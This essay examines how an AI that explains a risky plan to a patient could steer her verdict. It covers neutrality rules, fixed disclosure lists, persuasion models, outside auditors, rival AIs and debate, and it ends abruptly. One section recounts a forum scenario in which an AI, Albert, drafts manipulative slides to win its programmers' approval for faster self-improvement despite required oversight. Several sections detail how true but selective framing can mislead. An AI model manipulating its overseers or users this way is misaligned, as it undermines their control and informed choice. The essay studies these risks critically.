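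This is a sensible way for a government or an employer to choose a default for thousands of people, but it helps much less with Mara. If her verdict varies with the frame, the method can only estimate what she would want by looking at what people who seem similar to her chose. An AI that acted on that estimate would replace her endorsement with theirs.

### Neutrality rules for AI models

AI developers already face a version of this problem when users ask about politics. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no model can avoid favouring some viewpoints over others. Centrism is also a political position, and neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which people rank differently. Silence favours whichever side is already stronger. (In Mara's case it favours refusal, since without a briefing she stays as she is.) There are also technical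 obstacles, such as training data that reflects its authors' biases.

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so they think developers can still approximate it. They describe eight ways to do so, at the level of a single answer, a whole system, or all the systems in use. These would apply to Mara roughly as follows.

| Level | Approximation | In Mara's case |
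|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The AI won't discuss the treatment |
| Answer | Avoidance | It talks about ageing in general |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view of the treatment |
| Answer | Output transparency | It labels its briefing as favouring a yes |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives every patient the same briefing |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors Mara's own leanings |
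| System | System transparency | Its developer publishes its known biases |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Mara can consult AIs with different biases |

The clause rules out refusal and avoidance because Mara needs a briefing. Pluralism can overload her and make weak views look as credible as strong ones. Labels offer less protection than they seem to, since Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models still influence the political decisions of people who know about the bias. Reflective neutrality would be a poor check on a plan because it would mostly repeat Mara's first impressions back to her.

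Uniform neutrality seems more useful here than in politics. An AI that has to give everybody the same briefing can't search for the one most likely to persuade Mara in particular, though it could still pick one that persuades most people. But it also can't tailor the briefing to her needs. She takes blood-pressure pills, and a briefing for everybody might not mention how the treatment interacts with them.

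Developers' own rules cover more than balanced wording. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, bar an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should give balanced information and use neutral terms on contested political questions. The constitution also limits Claude to legitimate means of persuasion, such as evidence and sound arguments, and describes any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation.

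The disclosure test works well in Mara's case, because an honest explainer would not be comfortable saying, "I told you how many people survive because I predicted that you would otherwise refuse." But the constitution also lets Claude choose what to emphasise and frame hard news compassionately, provided it doesn't mislead anyone. This is humane and probably unavoidable, but it leaves the choice of frame with the AI.

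Checking whether models follow such rules is difficult. Fisher and colleagues tested how four models, all now old, approximated neutrality in single answers. On questions of political opinion, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without flagging it in 20.8% of its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too balanced on questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, presenting several viewpoints 68.8% of the time when the researchers wanted a direct answer.

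GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with it on 75% of a small sample. More seriously for this report, the test recorded the form of each answer but not its effect on readers. A briefing could present both sides of Mara's treatment and still lead nearly everyone to say yes. Testing for this would require giving different versions to different people and comparing their verdicts.

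### Albert's slides

Even if everyone agreed on what neutral meant, an AI might foresee that a neutral presentation would lead to a decision it believes is wrong. *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, a forum post by the pseudonymous Douglas_Reay, describes such a case. Albert is a young AI that improves itself slowly under close supervision. It wants to be friendly and open with its programmers, and trusts them to catch its mistakes. While they are out, it learns that a financial company is letting another AI, Bertram, improve itself as fast as it can. Albert concludes that Bertram will soon overtake it and that this would be dangerous, so it wants permission to improve itself faster.

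Albert prepares slides that present the situation as accurately and openly as it can. It predicts that the programmers will follow the procedure and hope for the best, because they have signed a contract that requires an oversight committee to approve any speed-up. Albert then drafts a second set of slides that it predicts will work, using phrases that recall horror films the programmers have seen and arguments that exploit their poor grasp of exponential growth.

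Some commenters would show the second set. One argues that if the programmers would later regret waiting more than they now object to acting, they are not moved enough by abstract evidence, and manipulating them is in their interest. But Albert's forecast of their regret comes from the same judgement that the programmers are supposed to check. Another commenter makes this point from Albert's side, arguing that the reason to listen to the programmers is that they will sometimes disagree, and that an AI that overrides them whenever they do has stopped believing that it is young and might be wrong.

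Another argument is that Albert should commit in advance never to manipulate the programmers, because a willingness to manipulate makes it less trustworthy in every situation, including all those in which it has miscalculated, and helps only in the rare ones where it is right and they are wrong. Albert should keep the commitment even in those rare cases. A critic in the thread replies that giving up a very useful technique in all circumstances is a drastic step that needs better evidence. Another commenter asks what should happen once Albert is much wiser than any human. The reply is that an AI is most dangerous at that point, so the commitment should last.

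Albert also can't be sure that the emergency is real. The programmers might have leaked incomplete information about Bertram on purpose, to see what Albert would do.

The objection most relevant to neutral presentation is that Albert has no neutral option. An explainer that can reliably predict how people will respond to each version influences them whichever one it shows, and even choosing slides over plain text has a foreseeable effect. That is true, but the two sets of slides still differ in how Albert arrived at them. It wrote the first to be accurate, before it had predicted anything, and the second to get the programmers' approval. If Albert would show the first set whatever it predicted, its prediction doesn't affect what the programmers see.

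One commenter thinks Albert should show neither, and that the programmers should have built it to warn them automatically when it considers manipulating them over something this important. The warning would tell them how seriously Albert takes the danger, which the neutral slides left out. Mara's AI could do this more simply by giving her the neutral briefing and then telling her separately that it expects her to refuse and thinks she would be making a mistake. That might sway her as much as any frame, but she would know that the AI was trying to sway her, and she could ask for its reasons.

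## Fixing the facts in advance

A neutrality rule still lets the AI write the briefing. Under the set-briefing reading, Mara could amend the clause so that someone else chooses the contents before the AI proposes anything. If the rule specifies four facts, such as the death rate and the expected gain in years, along with their order and wording, only one of the 190,080 possible briefings is allowed, and the AI's forecast of her verdict can't affect its contents.

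### Who writes the list

Medicine already has people who do this. In Texas, a state panel of six doctors and three lawyers publishes a list of procedures and the risks that doctors must disclose for each. If a doctor tells the patient the listed risks in the required form, courts presume the disclosure was adequate unless somebody shows otherwise. American rules on medical research specify what a consent form must contain. Since 2019 they have also fixed part of the order, by requiring the form to begin with a short summary of the key information.

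Instead of such a list, most courts have a standard for deciding, usually after something has gone wrong, whether the doctor should have mentioned a particular fact.

| Standard | What the doctor must disclose | Who could write Mara's list |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | What responsible doctors normally disclose | Experts on treatments like hers |
| Reasonable patient | What a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant | People who have studied what patients want to know |
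| Individual patient | What this particular patient would find significant | Nobody, until Mara says what she cares about |

*Canterbury v. Spence*, decided by a federal appeals court in Washington in 1972, is the best-known American case for the reasonable-patient standard. Jerry Canterbury was nineteen when he had back surgery. His surgeon hadn't told him that about 1% of such operations cause paralysis, and Canterbury ended up paralysed. The court held that doctors' customs can't determine what patients are entitled to know, because the decision about treatment belongs to the patient. About half of American states now follow this approach, and most of the others keep the professional standard.

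To win damages, a patient also has to show that the missing fact would have changed the decision. The court didn't want to rely on the patient's own testimony, since an injured patient will naturally say that a warning would have deterred him. It asked instead what a reasonable person in his position would have decided. So even a court that took the decision away from doctors still relied on a prediction of what a hypothetical patient would decide.

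The British case *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire* (2015) is closer to Mara's problem. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, and explained in court that women who heard about this risk would ask for caesareans, which she didn't think were in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was left with cerebral palsy.

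The obstetrician had left out a fact because she foresaw what the patient would decide if told. The Supreme Court responded by setting a standard for disclosure rather than for doctors' motives. It held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this patient would. Doctors must also discuss reasonable alternatives. Apart from a narrow exception for information that would seriously harm the patient's health, doctors can no longer withhold this information because of their own opinions about what the patient ought to choose.

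The second part of that test comes from the individual-patient standard, which would suit Mara best but is the hardest to write down beforehand. If she is working on a memoir, the blurring of old memories may matter more to her than the risk of death. Her AI is the obvious candidate to find that out. She could list what she cares about before the AI proposes anything, but she can only include what occurs to her.

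In *McCulloch v. Forth Valley* (2023), the Supreme Court decided that the professional standard still governs which alternatives count as reasonable. A doctor doesn't have to mention a treatment she considers unsuitable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. That may be sensible for doctors, but a similar rule for Mara would let the AI decide what to compare its plan with. The required facts could make the treatment look good because the AI never mentioned a milder one with most of the benefits and none of the deaths.

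### What decision aids achieve

Patient decision aids are the nearest thing to a set briefing that researchers have tested on a large scale. They are booklets, videos or websites about one medical decision, prepared before the patient arrives. An aid describes the options and their benefits and harms, usually in numbers, and helps the patient work out how much each benefit or harm matters to her.

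In a 2024 Cochrane review, Dawn Stacey and colleagues combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Compared with people who received usual care, people who used an aid:

- scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on tests of what they knew about the options
- were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks
- were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their own values.

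People who used a decision aid felt better informed and surer of what they valued than people who didn't, and they regretted their decisions about as much. Appointments took about a minute and a half longer when doctors used an aid during them.

This evidence is much better than the evidence for any kind of neutral wording, and it would justify giving Mara a set briefing even if her AI were as trustworthy as a good doctor. But usual care is an easy standard to beat. If 30 patients in 100 would otherwise have an accurate idea of the risks, an aid raises that to about 58, so 42 still would not.

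The trials also weren't designed to test whether a second aid, written with equal care by other people, would lead to the same verdicts. Aids do change verdicts. In 18 trials pooled in the 2017 edition of the review, people who used an aid were about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Perhaps the aids stopped doctors from steering patients towards surgery, or perhaps the aids themselves steered patients away from it. The measure of choices that match people's values suggests the first explanation, but researchers usually write the questions about values too. And in the tamoxifen trial, reversing the order of risks and benefits in an aid changed what women thought of the drug.

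### What the author couldn't foresee

Most decision aids cover choices that thousands of patients have already faced, so their authors know which harms to ask about. Mara's treatment is new, and somebody writing a list for life-extending drugs might well include deaths and reversibility but would be less likely to think of blurred memories. An AI that is good at finding new plans will often find ones with drawbacks that nobody has considered.

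The AI also has the list when it chooses what to propose. This does no harm if a plan's listed and unlisted qualities are unrelated, because a plan chosen for doing well on the four listed points will then be about average on the rest. But listed and unlisted qualities often trade off against each other. A higher dose might add years and also blur more memories, so an AI that searches for the largest gain in years will tend to find a treatment that is worse for memory.

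The list could end with a general requirement to disclose anything else a reasonable person would want to know. That would cover the memories, but the AI would decide what falls under it. It might be better to require the AI to report every way its plan differs from treatments the author had in mind, although somebody would still have to judge which differences are worth mentioning.

If the list sets only a minimum, the AI can add to it, and even irrelevant additions can affect people's beliefs. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave people evidence about which of two possibilities was true, mixed with truthful but irrelevant details. People should have ignored these details, but they sometimes revised their beliefs as though both possibilities had become equally likely. They did this most often when the details appeared as clues in a story, less often in an abstract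 problem about drawing from urns, and almost never when, instead of clues, they received an explicit message that there was no information.

Suppose the required facts leave Mara 30% confident that the plan is good, and she needs to be at least 50% confident to endorse it. If a few true but irrelevant anecdotes about patients bring her to 50%, she endorses it. Forbidding the AI from adding to the required facts would prevent this, but it would also stop the AI from telling her about the memories.

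Whoever writes the list also becomes an explainer. An author who is paid by a manufacturer, or who dislikes risky medicine, can favour one side when choosing the facts. Mara still gains something from the change of author, since a person who writes for every future patient, without knowing the plan, can't choose facts to sway her verdict in particular. She loses that advantage if the AI helps draft the list, because it may already have an idea of what it will propose.

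### Two failures and three successes

Suppose the list contains every relevant fact, and Mara hears all of them. She still has to work out what they imply, and the AI can offer to help. A rule could forbid the AI to say anything beyond the list, but then she could not ask it questions, which are her best protection against a bad list.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study an expert who can't change the facts a listener already has but supplies an interpretation of them. Formally, an interpretation is a claim about how probable those facts would be in each possible state of the world. The listener compares the interpretations she knows of, adopts the one that makes the facts most likely given her prior beliefs, and then uses it to update those beliefs correctly.

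In their example, an investor has to forecast whether an entrepreneur's next company will succeed. The entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. The investor starts by treating every success rate θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In truth a single rate applies to all the companies, so three successes in five give a forecast of (3 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 57%. The expert wants the investor to put money in, so he says that the entrepreneur changed after her second failure and only the last three companies count. Three successes in three raise the forecast to (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%.

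The investor checks how well each interpretation fits the record:

- One rate throughout: ∫(1 − θ)²θ³ dθ = 1/60, or 1.7%.
- A new rate after the second company: ∫(1 − θ)² dθ × ∫θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%.

The false interpretation fits five times as well as the true one, so she adopts it. It fits better because it uses a low rate for the failures and a high rate for the successes, while the true interpretation uses one rate for both.

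The expert also picked the turning point after seeing the results. Putting it after the first, third or fourth company would have given fits of 2.5%, 2.8% and 1.7%, and forecasts of 67%, 75% and 67%. His choice has both the best fit and the highest forecast.

The investor's mistake is to judge interpretations only by how well they fit the data, without considering how plausible they were beforehand. If she had thought there was a 5% chance that the entrepreneur's success rate would change, with each of the four turning points equally likely, she would have forecast 59%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners can't do this because they need experts to come up with interpretations. They also assume that listeners don't allow for the expert's freedom to choose an interpretation after seeing the data. Both assumptions seem reasonable for Mara. If the first two trials of her treatment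 failed and the next three succeeded, and the AI tells her that only the later ones used the current formula, she has little idea how often a change of formula matters that much.

Whoever writes the list could handle this case by requiring the date of every change to the treatment and evidence that each change made a difference. More generally, they can try to anticipate the excuses an explainer might offer for bad results and include the facts that would test them.

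### Why a longer list may not help

An interpretation can't both fit the data extremely well and change the listener's mind a great deal. If it implies that the data were expected, she has no reason to revise her beliefs. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody could use one successful free throw to convince a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James, since ordinary players make free throws all the time.

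If Mara starts at 30% and endorses at 50%, as she did with the test designed to get a yes, the data can have a probability of at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% under any interpretation that raises her belief to 50%.

Suppose the list requires only the result of a perfectly accurate test, which reports "pass" or "fail". Mara expected the plan to fail with 70% probability. If it does fail, the true interpretation fits better than any that would get her to endorse the plan, so she refuses.

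Now suppose the list requires the full record of every trial. Any particular record of that length is improbable, just as the entrepreneur's exact record had a probability of only 1.7%. An interpretation therefore has to exceed only a very low probability for Mara to endorse it. If she is willing to consider any story, the AI can find one that meets this threshold. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that more public data may not limit this kind of persuasion, because a longer record gives the expert more opportunities to claim that this time is different. Extra data do help if they have only one plausible interpretation.

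This is an argument for short lists of results that are hard to explain away. It conflicts with the argument for long lists that catch unforeseen harms, and the conflict doesn't seem to have a general solution. An author could put a few decisive results in the briefing and make the full record available to anyone who wants to check it.

### Advisers and investors with the same data

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested whether interpretations have this effect on real people. They paired 180 investors with 180 advisers over ten rounds. In each round, both saw the same record of a fictional company's good and bad years over a decade. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, that each executive had a fixed chance of a good year, and that the current one had been in charge for at least the last two years.

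The investor had to estimate the current executive's chance of success, and a more accurate estimate gave the investor a better chance of winning a bonus. Before the investor decided, the adviser sent a message with three numbers: the year of the change, and the chance of success before and after it. A third of the advisers did best if the investor's estimate was accurate, a third if it was high, and a third if it was low. Investors knew this, but not which kind of adviser they had. They also knew that advisers had no information beyond the record that both could see.

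A fully strategic investor would therefore have ignored the message. But investors whose advisers wanted a high estimate gave estimates 4.0 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than investors whose advisers wanted an accurate one. Advisers who wanted a low estimate lowered it by 5.6 points. The facts were the same in each comparison, so the adviser's incentives alone moved the estimate by almost 10 points.

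The advisers adjusted their stories to fit the record. Compared with advisers who aimed for accuracy, those who wanted a high estimate put the current executive's chance of success 12.5 points higher and the previous executive's 5.4 points lower. Advisers who wanted a low estimate did the opposite. Advisers also seemed able to influence investors who didn't accept their numbers, because investors gave more weight to the years that the adviser had assigned to the current executive.

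A shift of four or five points would change Mara's verdict only if she were already close to undecided. But these advisers were ordinary people who could send only three numbers. An AI could try thousands of interpretations and then discuss the best one with her for an hour.

### Three protections that didn't work

Barron and Fries also tried to protect investors, in versions of the experiment where the adviser knew the true numbers. The results therefore don't apply directly to cases where both sides have identical information. In the unprotected version, investors whose advisers had a reason to mislead them missed the truth by 15.3 points on average. The protections changed this very little:

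| Protection | Change in average error |
|---|---|
| The investor learns what the adviser stands to gain | −0.7 |
| The investor records his own interpretation before he hears the adviser's | +0.5 |
| The adviser can't see the company's record | −0.1 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Each protection had only 90 investors, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. For the first protection, the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 2.7 points.

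The second protection, a kind of nudge, is the most disappointing for Mara, because asking her to study the list and form a view before the AI speaks sounds sensible and would take little effort. The third was meant to stop advisers from tailoring their stories to the data. The equivalent for an AI is having to commit to its interpretation before the results come in, although an AI that knows the treatment well might guess most of the results.

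Disclosing the adviser's incentives made investors more sceptical and narrowed the gap between those with high-seeking and low-seeking advisers. But about 30% of the messages from advisers with a reason to mislead were true, and investors couldn't tell which. Disclosure reduced investors' errors when the adviser had lied and seemed to increase them when he had been honest, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. If Mara learns that the AI needs her approval, she may likewise discount what it says whether or not it is right.

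Barron and Fries (2025) registered a further experiment, *Narrative Persuasion 3*, to test disclosure and a more explicit warning in the version where both sides have the same data. The warning tells investors that advisers with other incentives may bias their messages, and reminds them that the adviser knows nothing extra. They planned for 720 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 2.7 points from an average effect of 4.8. The registration predates any results. A warning that halved the influence would be well worth adding to Mara's list, but a small improvement could go undetected.

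Another result from the 2024 paper is more encouraging. Some investors saw only the adviser's claim about the current executive, while others also saw the explanation behind it. On average the explanation made no difference to how persuasive the claim was, but explanations that fitted the record badly made it less persuasive than it was on its own. So the list could require the AI to explain how it gets from the facts to its recommendation. This wouldn't expose a well-crafted false story, but a careless one would give Mara a reason to doubt it.

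### When an accurate test backfires

The person who writes the list may be honest and know that a biased explainer will interpret whatever it requires. Jain (2023), in *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, asks what that person should do. In his model, this person designs a test and truthfully explains how it works. A biased narrator sees the result and offers a different account of the test. The listener again adopts whichever account makes the result more likely.

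Suppose Mara now starts at 40% instead of 30%, still endorses at 50%, and would consider any account of the test. The author requires a perfectly accurate test. If the plan fails, then on the true account a fail had a 60% chance. The AI replies that good plans always fail this test and bad ones fail two times in three. On that account, a fail had a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 80%, so it fits the result better than the true account does. It also leaves Mara at exactly 50%, so she endorses. If the plan passes, the AI agrees with the author and she endorses again.

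The author can do better with a less accurate test, one that fails every bad plan and half of the good ones. On the true account, a plan then fails with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 80%. The AI can no longer beat that probability, and Jain assumes that ties go to the honest side. After a fail, Mara's belief that the plan is good drops to 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%, so she refuses.

| What the list requires | Endorsed, out of 1,000 plans | Correct verdicts |
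|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 600 |
| The accurate test | 1,000 | 400 |
| The test that also fails half the good plans | 200 | 800 |

The accurate test is worse for her than no test. Jain mentions that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention acted on a similar worry when it published only part of its vaccination data, to reduce the risk that people would misinterpret the data.

Building Mara's list on this result would be rash. The less accurate test makes her refuse 200 good plans, and it is the right choice only for someone with her starting belief. If she had started at 30%, the AI couldn't have explained away a fail, and she would have reached the correct verdict on all 1,000 plans with the accurate test. An author who writes one list for everybody can't adjust it to each reader's opinions, and adjusting it would mean choosing facts for their effect on the reader's verdict.

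Jain's model suggests a better remedy, which is for the list to favour results with an obvious direction, such as deaths per hundred patients. The AI's bizarre account of the test turns a fail into evidence for the plan. When data have an obvious direction, a narrator in the model can exaggerate or play down a result but can't reverse its meaning, and nobody can plausibly present more deaths as good news. The AI could still tell Mara that the test is unreliable, but that would leave her near 40%, and she would refuse. The remedy doesn't help if she was inclined to accept before she saw the results, since the AI then only has to persuade her that they mean nothing.

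The listener also has to trust the author. Jain finds that a narrator becomes more persuasive as the listener's trust in the honest account declines, and that the listener can end up worse off than if she had no data, whatever test the author designs.

### Naming the common causes first

Some interpretations are claims about cause and effect. Suppose Mara's treatment does nothing, but patients who took it lived longer than people who didn't, only because healthier and richer people were more likely both to take it and to live long. A listener who accepts any story that fits the data will believe an AI that says the treatment lengthens life. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) shows that a listener can be misled even if she accepts a causal story only when the data rule out every alternative she can construct from the factors she knows about.

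Their own example is about business degrees and earnings, but the same argument works here. The AI tells Mara about one more factor, a gene that lengthens life and has nothing to do with who takes the treatment. She can check two facts:

1. Across all patients, the gene and the treatment are unrelated.
2. Among those who lived long, they are related, because long-lived people without the gene are likelier to have had the treatment.

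If a long life led people to take the treatment, the gene would be related to the treatment across all patients, but it isn't. The only explanation involving just these three factors that fits both facts is that the gene and the treatment each lengthen life. Her conclusion is false, even though she reasoned carefully and the AI told her nothing untrue.

To correct her, somebody would have to name *every* common cause. If they mention only health, she will still see that, among equally healthy patients, those who took the treatment live longer. They live longer because they are richer, but she goes on believing that the treatment works. It could therefore take dozens of facts to remove a false belief that one extra fact established. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove, however, that no selection of factors would let the AI persuade her that a causal link runs in the opposite direction to the true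 one.

Their listener never considers a cause that nobody has mentioned. Many people would at least ask whether healthier patients had chosen the treatment, and someone who suspected a hidden cause wouldn't regard the gene as proof. But people most need the explainer when they are new to a subject, and then they may well not think of the right causes.

An author who knew the common causes could require the AI to report results for patients of similar health and wealth. A better rule would require results from randomised trials. If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, neither health nor wealth can affect who takes it, and the author doesn't need to know all the common causes. Burkovskaya and Starkov leave experiments out of their model but expect them to make true causal links easier to demonstrate. Trials long enough to measure nine extra years of healthy life may not exist yet for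 Mara's treatment.

Their model also supports giving her the list *before* the AI says anything. They assume that a listener keeps her causal story until new data contradict it, so whoever speaks first has an advantage. If Mara already knows that health and wealth explain the whole difference, telling her about the gene has no effect. The first speaker has this advantage even when wrong. In the business-degree example, an employer who speaks first can use a scholarship lottery to convince an employee that high earnings lead people to take the degree. This is false too, but it protects him against the business school's claim that the degree raises earnings. If whoever wrote Mara's list gave her a mistaken account of why treated patients live longer, an honest AI might have to name every common cause to correct it.

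## Outside auditors and rival explainers

Whoever writes Mara's list must finish it before the AI proposes anything, so they can't respond to what the AI tells her. She could instead bring in someone who can respond. An auditor would read the briefing before she does and could send it back. An independent adviser would talk to her in private and answer her questions. A rival AI would argue against the treatment in front of her, and the first AI could reply.

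An auditor may notice a slant that Mara would miss, but she has to trust a check she never sees. An adviser can find out what she has misunderstood, but he then becomes another explainer who chooses his own words. A rival explainer is as biased as the first AI, but Mara knows the direction of each one's bias.

### The wife, the bank and the solicitor

English law has long experience with independent advisers. The main precedent is the House of Lords' judgment in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals. In each case a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or his company's. In seven, the bank wanted to enforce the security, and the wife said she had signed under her husband's undue influence. In the eighth, the wife sued her solicitor.

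Undue influence covers threats, but it also covers someone who abuses another person's trust without ever pressing her. The banks hadn't influenced anybody. But they knew that a husband who needs money has a motive to mislead his wife, so the law expects them to take precautions. In practice the bank asks for written confirmation from a solicitor that he has explained the transaction to her. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, set out what the solicitor has to do as a minimum:

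- explain the documents and their practical consequences, including that she could lose her home and go bankrupt
- explain how serious the risks are, including how much she could owe and that the bank might change the terms without asking her
- tell her clearly that the decision is hers alone
- check whether she wants to go ahead, or would rather he negotiated better terms.

The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without the husband, and use plain language. The bank must send the solicitor the financial details, and if it doesn't, the solicitor should refuse to confirm anything. The Law Society's *Undue influence*, its guidance for solicitors, adds that the solicitor must have the expertise to interpret those details.

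Most of this would apply well to Mara's case. The AI is in the husband's position, since it wants her agreement and has been explaining the plan to her. An adviser who had to cover the death rate, the irreversibility and her right to refuse, without the AI present, would undo much of the effect a selective briefing could have.

The protection has several gaps, though, and the judges knew about most of them. The largest is that the solicitor checks what the wife understands, not whether she is acting freely. The Court of Appeal had wanted him to make sure she was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her if she wasn't. Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far, because solicitors aren't equipped to investigate a marriage, many wives would be outraged by the questions, and someone would have to pay for the work. Yet he accepted that a person can fully understand a transaction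 and still enter it under another's undue influence. An adviser could likewise confirm that Mara knows all twelve facts without learning that the AI had spent a month making her comfortable with the idea.

The adviser also cannot veto a decision merely because it is unwise. He can tell the wife that the deal is bad for her, but he should withdraw only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her. He may even act for her husband if he sees no conflict of interest, because a separate solicitor costs more and she may prefer one she knows. Mara's equivalent would be an adviser supplied by the company that built her AI.

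If the advice is poor, the bank can usually still rely on the solicitor's confirmation, unless it knew or should have realised that he hadn't advised the wife properly. Her remedy is to sue him. That is reasonable when the loss is money, but damages wouldn't restore Mara's memories. The advice was often poor. The wives argued that the whole system was a charade, and Lord Nicholls called the quality of the advice "the most disturbing feature of some of the present appeals".

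Another part of the judgment may suit AI better than the solicitor's certificate does. If someone trusted another person with her affairs and then agreed to something that calls for an explanation, a court can infer undue influence unless the trusted person gives a satisfactory one. (A wife's ordinary guarantee of her husband's debts doesn't call for an explanation, because wives often have good reasons to give such guarantees.) Mara relies on the AI for nearly everything she knows about the treatment, which is irreversible and could kill her. A clause modelled on this rule would make the AI show how it arrived at its briefing, instead of making Mara prove that it steered her.

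### What a rival would reveal

An adviser who depends on the AI for information can only explain what the AI gives him. A rival that has its own information and wants Mara to refuse has a reason to tell her what the AI left out.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, assuming they can report only what they can prove. A sophisticated listener who knows what kinds of information the parties have, and what each party wants, may not need competition, because she can treat silence as bad news. Competition generally isn't enough for a listener who is unsophisticated or badly informed. For example, two AIs that both wanted Mara to have the treatment would both keep quiet about the deaths. Competition can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because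 one party will then want to prove any fact that the other wants to hide.

This would largely solve the problem with Mara's blood-pressure pills. The AI had a bad result in 25 cases out of 100 and concealed it, so its silence meant a two-thirds chance of harm. A rival with the same data would report all 25. If neither said anything, Mara could conclude that there was no data, and the chance of harm would be one half. But if the rival had only half the bad results, silence from both would still mean a 60% chance of harm.

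Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, study parties who choose what tests to run, as the AI did when it designed a test that got Mara to endorse 60% of plans. They show that competition can increase or decrease how much information is revealed. Competition is guaranteed to reveal at least as much as collusion, whatever the parties want, only if, roughly, the available tests let each party bring about any more informative result on its own, given what the others reveal.

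When Mara's AI and its rival both meet that condition, the result is very good for her. With the AI's test, she endorsed 600 plans out of 1,000, of which 300 were good. Suppose the rival can test those 600 further and proves that three particular plans are good. Of the other 597, 297 are good, so she is only 49.7% sure of each and refuses them all. The AI responds by exposing three bad plans, which leaves 297 good ones out of 594, and she endorses those 594 again. As long as any good plans are mixed with bad ones, either the AI or the rival can gain by revealing a little more. They have no reason to stop until she can tell all the good plans from the bad ones, and then she endorses only the 300 good ones.

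If only the AI can run tests on the treatment, the rival can't add anything, and Mara has only the test designed to get a yes. A rival is therefore much more useful if it can see the trial data and run new trials.

A laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, also called *Competition in Persuasion*, gives the theory some support. It compared one sender with two who reveal information publicly, one after the other. The two senders revealed more information in total than the single sender did.

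### When they argue about what the facts mean

Competition is much less reliable when the facts are public and the parties disagree about how to interpret them. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, a watchdog who tells the truth to the investor judging an entrepreneur's record makes no difference, because she already had the true account and dropped it for the expert's story, which fit the record better.

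The expert could go further if she were willing to consider any story. On the true account, the entrepreneur's exact record had a probability of 1 in 60. The expert could claim that the record was certain for entrepreneurs in the top sixtieth of success rates and impossible for everyone else. That story also gives the record a probability of 1 in 60, so it fits as well as the truth, and it raises her forecast to about 99%. Few real investors would accept such a contrived story, but it shows how little a watchdog constrains the expert when the record is improbable even on the true account.

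Replacing the outside auditor with a rival explainer who has his own agenda creates a different problem. Each explainer needs a story that fits the data better than the other's, and the best-fitting story is one in which the data were inevitable. Inevitable data aren't evidence of anything, so the listener returns to her initial beliefs.

Suppose Mara is 30% confident that a treatment is good for her and will endorse it if her confidence reaches 50%. A trial then succeeds, which has an 80% chance if the treatment is good and a 10% chance if it is bad. She ought to become 77% confident and endorse the treatment. The rival tells her that trials like this one always succeed. Her true account gave the success a probability of only 31%, and any story that leaves her at 50% or more can give it at most 60%. The rival's story gives it 100%, so she adopts that story, stays at 30% and refuses a treatment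 that the evidence supports.

The rival wins because it argues for the verdict Mara was already inclined to give. If she had started out in favour, the AI could have dismissed a failed trial in the same way. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that adding persuaders can dislodge a true belief that would have survived with fewer. Even an honest adviser may do better by telling her an untrue story that fits the data closely and leads her to the right conclusion, but no one should want Mara's adviser to make a habit of this.

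These results assume that she will consider any story. An explainer has less room to invent a story about a trial whose meaning is obvious, so a rival explainer would work better alongside a list of results that are hard to explain away.

Barron and Fries tested competition between accounts in their experiment with financial advisers. Investors saw two accounts of a company's record, one written by an adviser and the other giving the true process that had generated the data, and chose which was closer to the truth. They chose the adviser's account 49% of the time, so they did about as well as chance. But when the competing account fitted the record better, advisers wrote accounts that also fitted better and made less biased claims about the company's future. A good rival might therefore make Mara's AI more moderate even if she couldn't tell which was right.

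### Two AIs in front of a human judge

Alignment researchers have studied debate since Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

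Much of the early evidence comes from two 2024 studies. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, and found that when judges could see everything the debaters saw, they didn't consistently do better with debate than alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in both studies judges did worse with a single adviser than with debate. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger single advisers also got judges to agree with them more often, which made the judges less accurate.

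Two newer experiments measured what people believed before and after.

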